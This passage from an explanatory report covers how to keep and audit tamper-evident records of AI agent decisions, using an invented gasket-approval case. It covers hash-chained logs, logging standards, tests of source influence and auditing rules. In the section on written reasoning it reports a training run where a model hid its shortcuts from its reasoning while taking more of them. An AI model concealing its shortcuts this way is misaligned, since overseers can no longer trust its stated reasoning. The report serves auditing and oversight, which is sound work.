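| 4 | Agent opens the web page (edited) | 31f8 | b260 |
| 5 | Agent approves the gasket | a7d2 | 5e19 |

Record 4 no longer matches its stored hash. Record 5 also fails the check, although nobody changed it, because its hash depends on the hash of record 4. In a longer log, every later record would fail for the same reason.

A careful forger would also replace the stored hashes. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate them in moments and produce a consistent chain. To catch this, someone outside the forger's control must hold a hash from before the change. If the examiner had received a7d2 on the day of the decision, they would immediately see that a log ending in 5e19 had been altered. Signatures also help if the forger does not have the key.

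### Anchoring the log to an outside ledger

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that publishes hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single firm can easily rewrite. This is known as anchoring. It works as follows:

1. The recorder logs each event and links it to the previous one in a hash chain.
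2. After every 100 events, it combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root, M.
3. It joins the root to the value from the previous batch and hashes them together: R(t) = H(M(t) joined to R(t−1)), where H is the hash function.
4. It publishes R(t), which takes up 32 bytes, on the blockchain.

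To check one event, an examiner needs its record, the few hashes that connect it to R(t), and the published value. The firm does not have to show the other 99 events in the batch.

The researchers tested the design on an artificial log of 10,000 events. They tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two, and ran the checks each time.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Full system with anchoring |
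|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second, conflicting log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the final event or its deletion, because no later record depends on that event. There were no false alarms. The bottom row, where every hash was recalculated, is the most relevant to a firm that wants to deceive an examiner, because the result is effectively a second, conflicting log. This tampering was detected only by comparing the log with an outside copy.

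The full system took about 48 microseconds to record a typical event, against 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The extra time is negligible next to the time an agent spends on a web search. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a network that runs on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated these fees from 100 transactions on a test network and from assumed prices, so actual fees would vary.

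A firm can also choose how often to publish a hash. Events since the last published hash are less well protected, because an attacker who takes over the computer could still rewrite them. At one event per second, publishing after every 10 events means 10 seconds between hashes and costs $22.95 per 100,000 events on the cheaper network. Publishing after every 1,000 events means about 17 minutes between hashes and costs $0.23 per 100,000 events.

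Few regulated firms will need a blockchain for this. The researchers recommend it mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the evidence. A plant and its regulator can agree on one in advance, such as a time-stamping authority, or the plant can send its auditor the latest hash every evening. The researchers consider a hash chain in unalterable storage sufficient for internal audits.

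The prototype also made logs easier to search. In one staged incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches in the plain log, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured records returned only that one. The researchers staged the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so the improvement would probably be smaller in a real case.

### False entries and events that nobody logged

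A hash chain reveals changes made to an entry after it was recorded, but not an entry that was false from the start. An attacker who controls the computer can also add false entries from then on that link correctly into the chain.

Missing events are just as hard to detect. The recorder logs only the calls that pass through it. If the gasket agent had opened the web page in a browser that the recorder did not cover, the log would show only two lookups and an approval. The record numbers would still have no gaps, and the chain would still verify.

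Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on secure hardware that can prove to an outsider which code it is running. An examiner could then confirm that the plant had not replaced or disabled the approved recorder. They have not built this, and they acknowledge that it would not prevent every way of bypassing the recorder.

### Records from the user, the agent and the outside service

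A record held by someone else can expose some omissions. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, May 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and each outside service log their own part in a task. Every request carries a shared identifier so that an auditor can combine the records later. Like Sharif's draft, the proposal is an individual submission to the IETF.

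The draft describes four types of record:

- interaction records, for prompts, replies and approvals;
- action records, for what happened when a tool or service carried out a request;
- delegation records, for authority that one party hands to another;
- authorization transition records, for changes in what the agent may do.

If the supplier database took part, its log would show that the plant's agent queried it about the gasket at 10.42 and, if the supplier kept the response, what the database returned. The examiner would notice if the plant's own log lacked that query or gave a different temperature limit. This is an advantage over the other formats, which rely on records from the firm under examination.

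However, the supplier would have to cooperate, and the anonymous website would have no reason to. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion between everyone involved. A firm could ask for these records in its contract with a database company, but would have little chance of getting them from most websites.

A September revision, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), adds an example in which a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Three agents handled the request, one each for the user, the booking agency and the airline, and linked records would show which of them went wrong. The revision also lets each agent store its own records and send copies to the agents it works with. This is more convenient than keeping them in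 an independent store but requires more trust in the firms that run the agents.

The design is much less specific about sources. Its field names are placeholders. Its sample action record gives the service and the operation (creating a calendar event). It has no entry for a document that the agent read.

### What OpenTelemetry records about retrieval

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data software produces for monitoring. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes retrieval in more detail than either internet draft. A retrieval record can include the data source, the query text and the documents returned, each with an identifier and a relevance score.

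Recording the query and the retrieved documents is opt-in. A plant that kept the default settings could learn that the agent had searched a particular data source, but not which documents it received. Text returned by other tools is also left out by default. This default is sensible because the text can be large and sensitive, but a firm that wants an audit trail has to change the settings before the agent makes its first decision.

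Three fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list are easy to misread. The provider name identifies the AI provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, not the document's publisher. The relevance score rates how well a document matched the query. The search system assigns it before the model receives any documents, so a document with a score of 0.95 may have had no effect on the decision. Evaluation scores rate the model's response, not its sources.

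The conventions describe the model better. They have fields for its name, temperature (which controls how much its output varies) and random seed, all of which would help someone rerun the decision.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the website of the software company TrueFoundry.

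### A full record of the gasket decision

An examiner investigating the leak would want a record of the whole decision and of each source behind it. All the details here are invented.

| Entry | Gasket decision |
|---|---|
| Request | Maintenance engineer, Tuesday 3 March 2026, 10.42.05: "Will this part do?" |
| Decision | Approved at 10.42.51; work order raised |
| Alternatives | Two other gaskets, both rejected because of their temperature limits |
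| Agent | Software version, model version and settings, and a copy of its standing instructions |
| Human approval | None |
| Recorder | A gateway separate from the agent; record signed |
| Previous record's hash | 31f8 |

The second part has a column for each source.

| Entry | Joint standard | Supplier database | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Clause 7.2 | The new part's entry: limit of 200°C | Third paragraph: the material resists the solvent |
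| Version | Fourth edition, in force that day | Last changed 12 January 2026 | None given; read at 10.42.31 |
| Fingerprint | 9b40 | c7e2 | 15da |
| Copy | In the plant's technical library | Saved with the record | Saved with the record |
| Provider | Standards body | Database company, using the maker's figures | Unknown |
| Validation level | Committee review, for dimensions and pressure | Database company compared it with the maker's data sheet, for temperature | None |
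| Validation expires | When the next edition appears | 12 January 2027 | Not applicable |
| Agent's stated use | Fit and pressure | Temperature | Resistance to the solvent |
| Influence measured? | No | No | No |

Before raising the work order, the plant's software could check the record for any claim whose only source has no known provider and no validation, such as the solvent claim here. If it found one, it could send the approval to an engineer.

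The agent could not fill in all of this itself, because a web page or database entry rarely shows who checked it. The plant would need a register of the sources it trusts, with the provider, validation level and expiry date of each. The software would copy those details into the record whenever the agent opened a source, and enter "unknown" for anything not on the register. Staff would have to keep the register up to date, which is probably the largest burden of a record like this.

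The expiry date is particularly useful for agents with memory. If this agent stored the 200°C limit and used it again in February 2027, the software could flag that the validation had expired.

The entries for whether anyone measured influence will often be "no", because measuring it takes extra runs of the agent. A "no" is better than a blank, which could also mean that someone measured the influence and found none. Until someone measures it, the web page's link to the approval is what Wang and colleagues call a candidate link, meaning that the page's content may have contributed but nobody has established that it supports the conclusion. If the plant measures the influence after the leak, it should put the result in a new record that refers to this one, because changing the original would break the chain.

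### Which fields each format has

In this table, "extension" means that a firm may add the entry, but the format does not define it.

| Entry | Agent Audit Trail | Auditing architecture | OpenTelemetry | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Extension | Lacks | Has, if switched on | Has |
| Source version | Extension, except for sanctions lists | Lacks | Extension | Lacks |
| Fingerprint | Has, for the tool's whole response | Planned | Extension | Has |
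| Provider | Extension, except for sanctions screening | Names the service called | Extension | Lacks |
| Validation level | Extension | Lacks | Extension | Lacks |
| Expiry | Extension | Lacks | Extension | Lacks |
| Influence | Extension | Lacks | Extension | Lacks |
| Model and settings | Model name optional; settings not defined | Lacks | Has | Lacks |
| Protection against tampering | Has | Optional | Lacks | Has |

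Extensions are enough for a single plant to keep good records, but they work less well for an examiner who visits fifty plants. One plant may call a field "reviewed by" and another "approval status", so a search written for one log will fail on the other. An industry could fix this fairly easily by agreeing on names for the source, version, provider, validation level, expiry and influence. Its firms could then add the same fields to either Agent Audit Trail or OpenTelemetry.

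### Personal data and the cost of logging

Full logs can collect a lot of personal data and become a target for thieves. The gasket record contains almost no personal data, but a full record of the car-loan decision would include the applicant's credit file, bank transactions and supposed employer. Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept that agents' audit records are inherently revealing. A bank has to keep much of this information anyway, so logging less would not be enough to avoid the problem, but the bank can limit who can read it.

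Sharif's solution is to log only fingerprints and keep any raw text in a separate system with its own access controls. This works well for long documents but is weaker for short, predictable data, despite the draft's claim that nobody can recover content from its fingerprint. Common US credit scores run from 300 to 850, so a thief who found the fingerprint of a score could calculate the fingerprints of all 551 possible scores and see which one matched. Adding a secret random value to the data before fingerprinting it would prevent this, but the draft does not require it.

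Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each event with a separate key. A bank can give an examiner the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the examiner cannot read the others. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can derive the key to every event in it.

Separate storage also makes it easier to restrict access. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store sensitive text separately and keep only a reference to it in the log. Sharif recommends a second, unalterable copy of the log, maintained by a compliance team or an outside auditor. Even if a log contains no readable text, the identifier that links records across companies can reveal to an outside service roughly how large a task is and who worked on it earlier. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where the services do not need to compare records.

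Deleting old records limits how much a thief can take. Sharif recommends keeping logs for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, but US lenders and brokers must keep many records for longer. A firm therefore has to set a retention period for each type of decision and delete the records when that period ends.

Sometimes a person has the right to have data erased before the log's retention period ends. Removing a record would break the hash chain, so Agent Audit Trail replaces it with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's number, time and original hash but not its content. An examiner can see that the firm deleted something and what reason it gave. A dishonest firm could use a tombstone to hide an awkward decision, so an auditor should compare the tombstones with the erasure requests the firm received.

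If the records are encrypted, the firm can destroy the key instead. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting one event's key is not enough, because the firm could derive it again from the batch's key material. The firm would have to destroy or replace that material, which also affects the other events in the batch. Agent Flight Recorder does not claim that this would satisfy European privacy law.

Storage is a minor expense by comparison. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. Copies of the sources would add about 365 gigabytes a year if each record came with a new 100-kilobyte page. But many decisions rely on the same documents, and the fingerprints show when two copies are identical, so the firm needs to store each version only once.

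## Measuring how much a source changed the decision

To learn whether the web page changed the gasket decision, someone has to run the agent again with the page removed or altered. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, mostly on question-answering tasks and often with small models. Their results suggest that citations and written reasoning are poor substitutes for a rerun.

### Five facts that are easy to confuse

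A log can hold several facts about a source that look like evidence of influence. For the web page, they are as follows.

| Fact | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The agent's software fetched the page | Read the log of tool calls |
| Relevant | The page deals with the gasket material and the solvent | Read the page, or use the search system's score |
| Supportive | The page, if true, backs the claim that the material resists the solvent | Compare the page with the claim |
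| Cited | The agent named the page in its answer | Read the answer |
| Influential | The agent would have been less likely to approve the gasket without the page | Run the agent again without the page |

The agent might have approved the gasket without the web page, even if the page was relevant, supported the claim and appeared in the answer. An advertisement that criticises a rival gasket without giving any evidence about it might still make the agent less likely to choose that rival.

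A citation doesn't prove that a source was used, because citations can depend on things unrelated to the evidence. *CITECHOICE* (2026) tested 113 documents both as ordinary prose and as a bulleted list, with the same words in the same order. The change of layout alone changed citation credit by 6.7 percentage points.

### Repeating the decision without one source

The simplest test of influence is called leave-one-out. The plant runs the agent many times with all its sources, then many times with one source missing, and compares the approval rates:

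influence = approval rate with all sources − approval rate without that source

Suppose the plant runs each version of the gasket decision 20 times. These results are invented.

| Version | Approvals | Approval rate | Influence of the missing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 19 of 20 | 95% | |
| Without the joint standard | 18 of 20 | 90% | 5 points |
| Without the supplier database | 6 of 20 | 30% | 65 points |
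| Without the web page | 19 of 20 | 95% | 0 points |

The supplier database clearly mattered most. The result for the standard depends on a single run and could easily be chance. The plant would need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 95% to 90%. The zero for the web page is also uncertain, because with 20 runs the true effect could be nearly 20 points in either direction.

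If the zero is accurate, the agent would have approved the gasket with no outside evidence about the solvent that later caused the leak, since no other source covered it. An examiner would probably find that more worrying than reliance on a weak web page.

The plant also has to decide what the agent may do when a source is missing. If the plant replays the saved text of the other two sources and blocks new searches, the test measures the effect of the missing page. If the agent can search again, it may find another page with the same claim, so the test measures whether the agent needed the original. Either test is reasonable, but the record should state which one the plant ran. In both cases the plant must disconnect the agent from its real systems, or the 80 runs could raise dozens of work orders.

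### Changing a source instead of removing it

An agent may approve the gasket even without the web page because its model learned the same claim in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory while citing a document. They chose a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

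They tested six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims that came from the passages, so a reader could not use the citations to tell which claims came from memory.

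Software built to check whether a cited passage supports a claim did not help either. It did no better than chance at identifying the claims that came from the model's memory, partly because it often failed to detect that an edited passage gave a different date. But even a perfect checker would fail on unedited documents, because a passage can fully support a claim that the model produced from memory.

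The plant could test the gasket decision the same way, by changing the saved page to state that the solvent destroys the material. If the agent then refuses the gasket, it is using the page, and it probably assumes a material is resistant when it finds nothing to the contrary. If it still approves the gasket, it is ignoring the page.

The choice of false value affects the result. One model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, but in 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. Their early results were also about double what they should have been, because they had edited the passages but left the true dates in the titles. In about a quarter of cases, their largest Qwen model's answer included both the false date and the true one, with a warning that the source looked wrong. Today's much larger models may detect such edits more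 often, so testers should make small, plausible changes.

### ProvenAI's four verdicts

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, combine citations and leave-one-out in one audit. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, and a small language model with 3 billion parameters. For each question the system retrieves ten documents, and the model answers and cites up to two. The system then removes one document at a time, generates a new answer and calculates a score:

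influence score = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

Both change scores range from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The system compares each score with a threshold to give the document one of four verdicts. Faizan and Alharthi report the verdicts for one question, which asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality.

| Verdict | Did the model cite it? | Did the score reach the threshold? | Documents in the example |
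|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Hallucinated citation | Yes | No | 1 |
| Uncited influential | No | Yes | 7 |
| Low influence | No | No | 1 |

The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that HotpotQA lists as evidence, but one of them fell below the threshold and seven uncited documents reached it. An audit of citations alone would have missed this mismatch, which Faizan and Alharthi call the citation-influence gap.

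The example shows that the gap can occur, but not how large it usually is. In the full evaluation of 7,405 questions, 53.5% of answers were correct and the average citation score was 71.6%. Faizan and Alharthi switched off the influence test for that evaluation because it would have needed 11 runs per question instead of one.

In the example, the gap may also be smaller than the verdicts suggest. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1. If that is the average for the ten documents, none can have scored below about 0.65, including the two that missed the threshold. Removing almost any document therefore changed most of the output. The threshold is normally the median score for that question, so the verdicts show how documents compare with each other, not whether a document had no effect. "Hallucinated citation" is also a misleading name for a real document that the model cited correctly.

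The score measures changes in wording, which can be large even when the conclusion, such as an approval, stays the same. That is reasonable for written answers, but a plant should compare the agent's decisions instead.

Faizan and Alharthi set out when a change in the answer is good evidence of influence. The model must be close to deterministic, meaning that it gives its preferred next word a probability of at least 1 − ε at each step, where ε is small. If removing a document then changes the answer, the model's probabilities must have shifted by at least:

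2 × (½ − ε)²

The shift is measured as KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two sets of probabilities differ. For ε = 0.1, the shift must be at least 0.32. Without this minimum, the answer might have changed by chance.

A document can influence the model without changing its answer. If removing a document cuts the probability of the preferred word from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still chooses the same word and the score stays at zero. An auditor can therefore treat a changed answer as evidence of influence, but can't rule out influence when the answer stays the same. Repeated runs at the agent's normal settings could show approvals becoming less frequent before the most common answer changes.

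### When two sources contain the same fact

Leave-one-out fails when another source can substitute for the one removed. Suppose the gasket agent had read the temperature limit in both the supplier database and the maker's data sheet, and either was enough for approval. Removing only one would not change the decision, so the test would show no effect for either source.

| Sources available | Approval rate |
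|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Database only | 0.9 |
| Data sheet only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Removing either the database or the data sheet alone leaves the approval rate at 0.9. Leave-one-out therefore gives each an influence of zero, although together they raised the rate by 0.8.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids this. It adds the sources one by one in every possible order and averages the increase that each brings. The database brings 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second:

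Shapley value of the database = ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.4

The data sheet also gets 0.4, and the two values add up to the full 0.8.

Duplicates are common in business documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found a second copy of a required fact for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. They then hid parts of documents from four models. In 41% to 56% of cases where a copy was present, hiding only the original passage failed to show that the answer depended on the fact. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 94% of its correct answers when the original was hidden, but only 53% when every known copy was hidden. Each model had only 25 to 32 such answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the effect was large in all four.

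The same problem occurs in teams of agents. Leave-one-out is sensitive to overlap between agents' work, and in one example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it assigned zero credit to an agent that had a credit of 3.0 under the reference method.

Calculating the Shapley value takes many runs because it needs a result for every combination of sources. At 20 runs per combination, three sources need 160 runs for their eight combinations, and ten sources need 20,480 runs for their 1,024. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents.

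Methods that need less computation can measure something other than a source's effect on the decision. *MaxShapley* (2025) breaks an answer into key points, has a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from those ratings. The resulting values measure support, which is a sensible basis for paying publishers for useful content, but a source can support an answer without having changed it. Search relevance is also a poor substitute for Shapley values. In summaries of information about 24 products, *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) found that dividing credit by relevance produced an average error of more than 30% compared with the Shapley values, while dividing it equally produced an error of more than 150%.

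For most audits, removing all copies of a fact together is simpler. Yuan and colleagues built software that finds copies and hides them as a group, and it closed 78% of the gap between hiding one passage and hiding every copy listed in the study's annotations. The plant would remove the database entry and the data sheet in the same run, see approvals fall to 10%, and conclude that the decision depended on the temperature limit. Because the database only passes on the maker's figures, this would also show how much the decision depended on the maker. Neither this test nor the Shapley value can show which of the two copies the agent relied on.

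### Whether agents respond to a source's authority

If an agent's software labels each source with its provider and validation level, the agent could use the labels to give weak sources less weight. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose a tool and fill in two details, such as the recipient of an email. Each task had a policy that allowed some sources, such as current user requests and trusted records, to determine the choice, but not others, such as external notes and out-of-date records.

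The researchers added one statement to each task and changed only the label on its source, from trusted to untrusted, while keeping the statement's wording and position the same. In one task, the correct action was to exchange a customer's items, and the added statement either supported the exchange or called for cancelling the order.

Changing the label altered 5.4% of the agents' choices when the statement contradicted the correct action and 1.7% when it supported the correct action. The results for statements that contradicted the correct action varied greatly between models.

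| Model | Error rate without the statement | With it, labelled trusted | With it, labelled untrusted | Choices that changed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 15.0% |
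| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

Changing the label from trusted to untrusted helped more often than it hurt, correcting 4.0% of choices and introducing errors in 1.2%. But a statement labelled untrusted still raised the overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%, so the agents did not fully disregard it. The errors with a trusted label are harder to interpret, because an agent that follows one trusted source over another has not obviously done anything wrong.

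When models were given an untrusted contradictory statement, the policy reduced the error rate from 14.9% to 9.5%. Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, but DeepSeek's did not improve. A firm should therefore tell its agent which sources it may use to settle which questions, and test whether its own model complies.

Liao and colleagues also removed one piece of valid evidence at a time. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent chose correctly with everything present, wrongly without the valid evidence, and correctly again when the researchers removed the unauthorised material too. In one example, a traveller had asked for two checked bags, but an old preference specified four. Qwen3-4B booked two bags when it had both entries, four when it had only the old preference, and two when it had neither. The old preference visibly affected the booking only when the current request was missing. Similarly,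 a weak source that normally has no effect on an agent's decision might determine it when a better database is offline.

These rates come from tasks the researchers designed to contain conflicting evidence, so they do not show how often real agents make such errors. The labels were also plain text in the prompt, whereas a real agent may have to judge a source's authority from the tool or website that supplied it. Outside annotators agreed with the researchers on 79% of judgements about whether evidence was valid, unauthorised or neutral.

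### What the agent's written reasoning adds

Logging the agent's reasoning takes far less computation than rerunning the decision. The source that mattered may appear in that reasoning, but the reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by giving the model a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers marked the correct options in a regular pattern or attributed an answer to an authority, and models followed these cues without mentioning them. Other researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. In one comparison, models trained to reason at length were considerably more faithful than ordinary models, but the comparison tested only one type of hint. The review notes that faithfulness depends on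 the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model, so a good result on exam questions may not apply to a gasket decision.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more precise definition. The prompt should affect the answer only through the written reasoning, and three conditions follow:

- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning is enough to determine the answer.
- *Completeness*: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds little further information about the answer.
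- *Necessity*: the model needs the reasoning to reach the answer.

An auditor who only reads the log can judge the first condition at best. The gasket agent's reasoning might lead from the standard to approval even if the model would have approved the part anyway after reading the prompt. To test necessity, the plant could keep the sources the same, delete or change a step in the reasoning, and see whether the decision changes.

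Training can make reasoning less informative without making the model behave better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

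In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Training shortcuts differ from outside sources, but penalising mentions of either could plausibly have the same effect. If a developer trained an agent not to mention unreliable websites, the agent might stop naming them but keep using them. A firm that plans to rely on logged reasoning should ask the model's developer whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

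Written reasoning is still worth keeping, partly because it suggests which source to test first. If the gasket agent wrote that the web page had settled the solvent question, the plant would know to start with that page. But a lender that must give accurate reasons for refusing credit should not simply copy them from the agent's reasoning.

### Cost, chance and retired models

The gasket test needs 80 runs, which a plant can easily do after a leak. An insurer that makes 10,000 decisions a day would need 800,000 runs a day to test them all the same way. Most firms will have to test a sample, along with any decision that someone disputes. They should start with sources that have a low validation level.

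Screening can reduce the work when there are many sources. For tasks with 16 pieces of evidence, Liao and colleagues tested single items and pairs first, then examined only the eight most promising items in detail. This took 193 evaluations instead of 697, but the screening removed 12% of the unauthorised items before the detailed examination.

Models can also give different answers to the same input. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on 3% of control questions when nothing had changed. If a plant runs the decision once with the web page and once without it, it cannot tell whether the page changed the answer or the model would have switched anyway, so it should always repeat the unchanged version too. The plant could detect smaller effects with fewer runs if it had the model's internal probabilities, but developers of closed models often do not provide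 these.

The most serious obstacle is that developers withdraw old models. The examiner of the gasket decision arrives five months later, when the version that approved the part may no longer be available. A newer version might respond quite differently to the same sources. The five models Liao and colleagues tested differed widely in how often a label changed their choices, and Abbas and colleagues found that two models of similar size answered from memory 8.2% and 15.7% of the time.

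A firm can avoid this by measuring influence for its most important decisions while the model is still in service. It could also use an open model and keep a copy, or negotiate access to the old version for as long as it must keep the records. If the plant did none of this, it can still test the newer model, but it should record the result as evidence about that model and mark the influence on the original decision as unmeasured.

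## How an auditor tests whether a decision can be rebuilt

Rerunning the gasket decision is useful only if the auditor can trust the record of its inputs. Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, because much of their evidence comes from the company they are auditing. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules on what evidence auditors of public companies need and how they document it. These rules do not apply to a chemical plant's maintenance decisions, but an auditor could borrow most of the method.

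### Whether an experienced stranger can follow the work

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* covers the files that auditors keep on their own work. A file must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

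The PCAOB assumes that the reader understands auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the file need not explain basic accounting. For the gasket, the equivalent reader would be an engineer who knows pipe joints but has never worked at the plant. This engineer should be able to tell from the record alone how the agent came to approve the part.

An amended version of AS 1215 takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than planned, because PCAOB (2025) postponed a package of related rules. The test was already in the text printed in the Federal Register (2004), and PCAOB adapted it from GAO's documentation standard for government audits.

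Several other rules in AS 1215 would work well for agents. One requires auditors to keep information about a significant issue if it contradicts their conclusions. Under that rule, if the gasket agent had also opened a page warning that the solvent attacks the material, the plant would need to keep that page too.

An oral explanation can clarify the written evidence in a file but cannot fill a gap on its own. An engineer's memory of what the agent usually reads would therefore not replace a missing log entry. The agent's own explanation, written in August, would be even weaker evidence.

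Auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report and generally keep it for seven years. After the 14 days, they may add documents if they record a date, a name and a reason, but they may not remove any.

### Evidence that comes from outside the company

PCAOB's *AS 1105* has separate rules for information a company produces and electronic information it receives from others. Auditors must test whether the company's own information is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. The plant's log would fall under this rule.

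The new rule on outside information, paragraph .10A, applies to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so the 2026 audit is the first for calendar-year companies. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed the information, or test its controls over handling it.

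The audit firms' trade body, CAQ (2025), told PCAOB that informal discussions with PCAOB staff were not enough and that firms needed published guidance or an amendment. PCAOB responded with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), under which an auditor may skip the separate testing if there is no more than a remote possibility that a modification has made the information unreliable. PCAOB's staff then published *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), which covers three situations.

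| Outside information | What the company does with it | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| PDF invoices from many vendors, each for a small share of costs | Stores them unchanged | Can skip separate testing |
| A daily feed of customer payments from the bank | Converts it into another format for its own system | Compares a selection with bank statements, or tests the controls |
| Tax rates from each jurisdiction | Enters them by hand into its tax system | Compares them with the rates on the tax authorities' websites |

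An agent often reads a processed version of a document. Software may have converted a PDF to plain text, cut a long page or had another model summarise it. An auditor would want both the document as it arrived and the text the model received, because a summary could drop the word "not" from a warning about a solvent.

Paragraph .10A is mainly about whether the company changed the information, and an exact copy of the anonymous web page would easily satisfy that part. AS 1105's general rules on reliability are more useful here because they treat evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Nobody can establish that an anonymous author is knowledgeable or independent. Auditors must also consider any disclaimer that a third party attaches to its evidence. The supplier database might disclaim responsibility for the gasket maker's figures.

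The PCAOB has not yet explained how these rules apply when a company uses AI in its financial reporting. Its agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists planned staff guidance on "super intelligence", the term the OCC also uses for AI.

### Rebuilding the gasket decision

Suppose the plant kept a full record of the gasket decision, with a saved or library copy of each source, and an auditor arrives in August, after the leak.

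The auditor first picks the decision to test. The plant should not choose it, because it could offer one it already knows it can explain. In this case, the leak determines which decision to test. The auditor notes the work order number so that another auditor can retrieve the same case. If the plant has no record of the decision, the test ends, and the auditor should ask how many other decisions are missing.

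The auditor next checks the log against lists that neither the agent nor its recorder wrote. The maintenance system's list of work orders shows whether each of the agent's approvals has a record. The company's network gateway shows which outside sites the agent's account contacted, and the technical library's access log shows which standards it opened. The auditor has to start from these lists and look for each item in the agent's log, because starting from the log would confirm that its entries are real but wouldn't reveal missing ones.

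If the gateway shows that the agent contacted a second website at 10.42 and that contact is missing from the log, the agent may have read something that the auditor cannot see. The recorder may not cover one of the agent's tools, so the gap does not prove that anyone hid the contact. Either way, a rerun from the logged sources could produce a different decision from the one the agent made.

The auditor then recalculates the fingerprint of each saved source and compares it with the one in the log. A mismatch means the copy is not the text the agent read. The plant may have edited it, saved a later version or extracted the text differently, so the auditor should rule out the innocent causes before suggesting tampering. If the copy is missing, nobody can confirm what the agent read unless the provider still has that version. For the joint standard, the auditor could get the fourth edition directly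 from the standards body, which AS 1105 would treat as more reliable than a copy from the plant.

Matching fingerprints do not show that the sources support the decision, so the auditor also has to read the passages.

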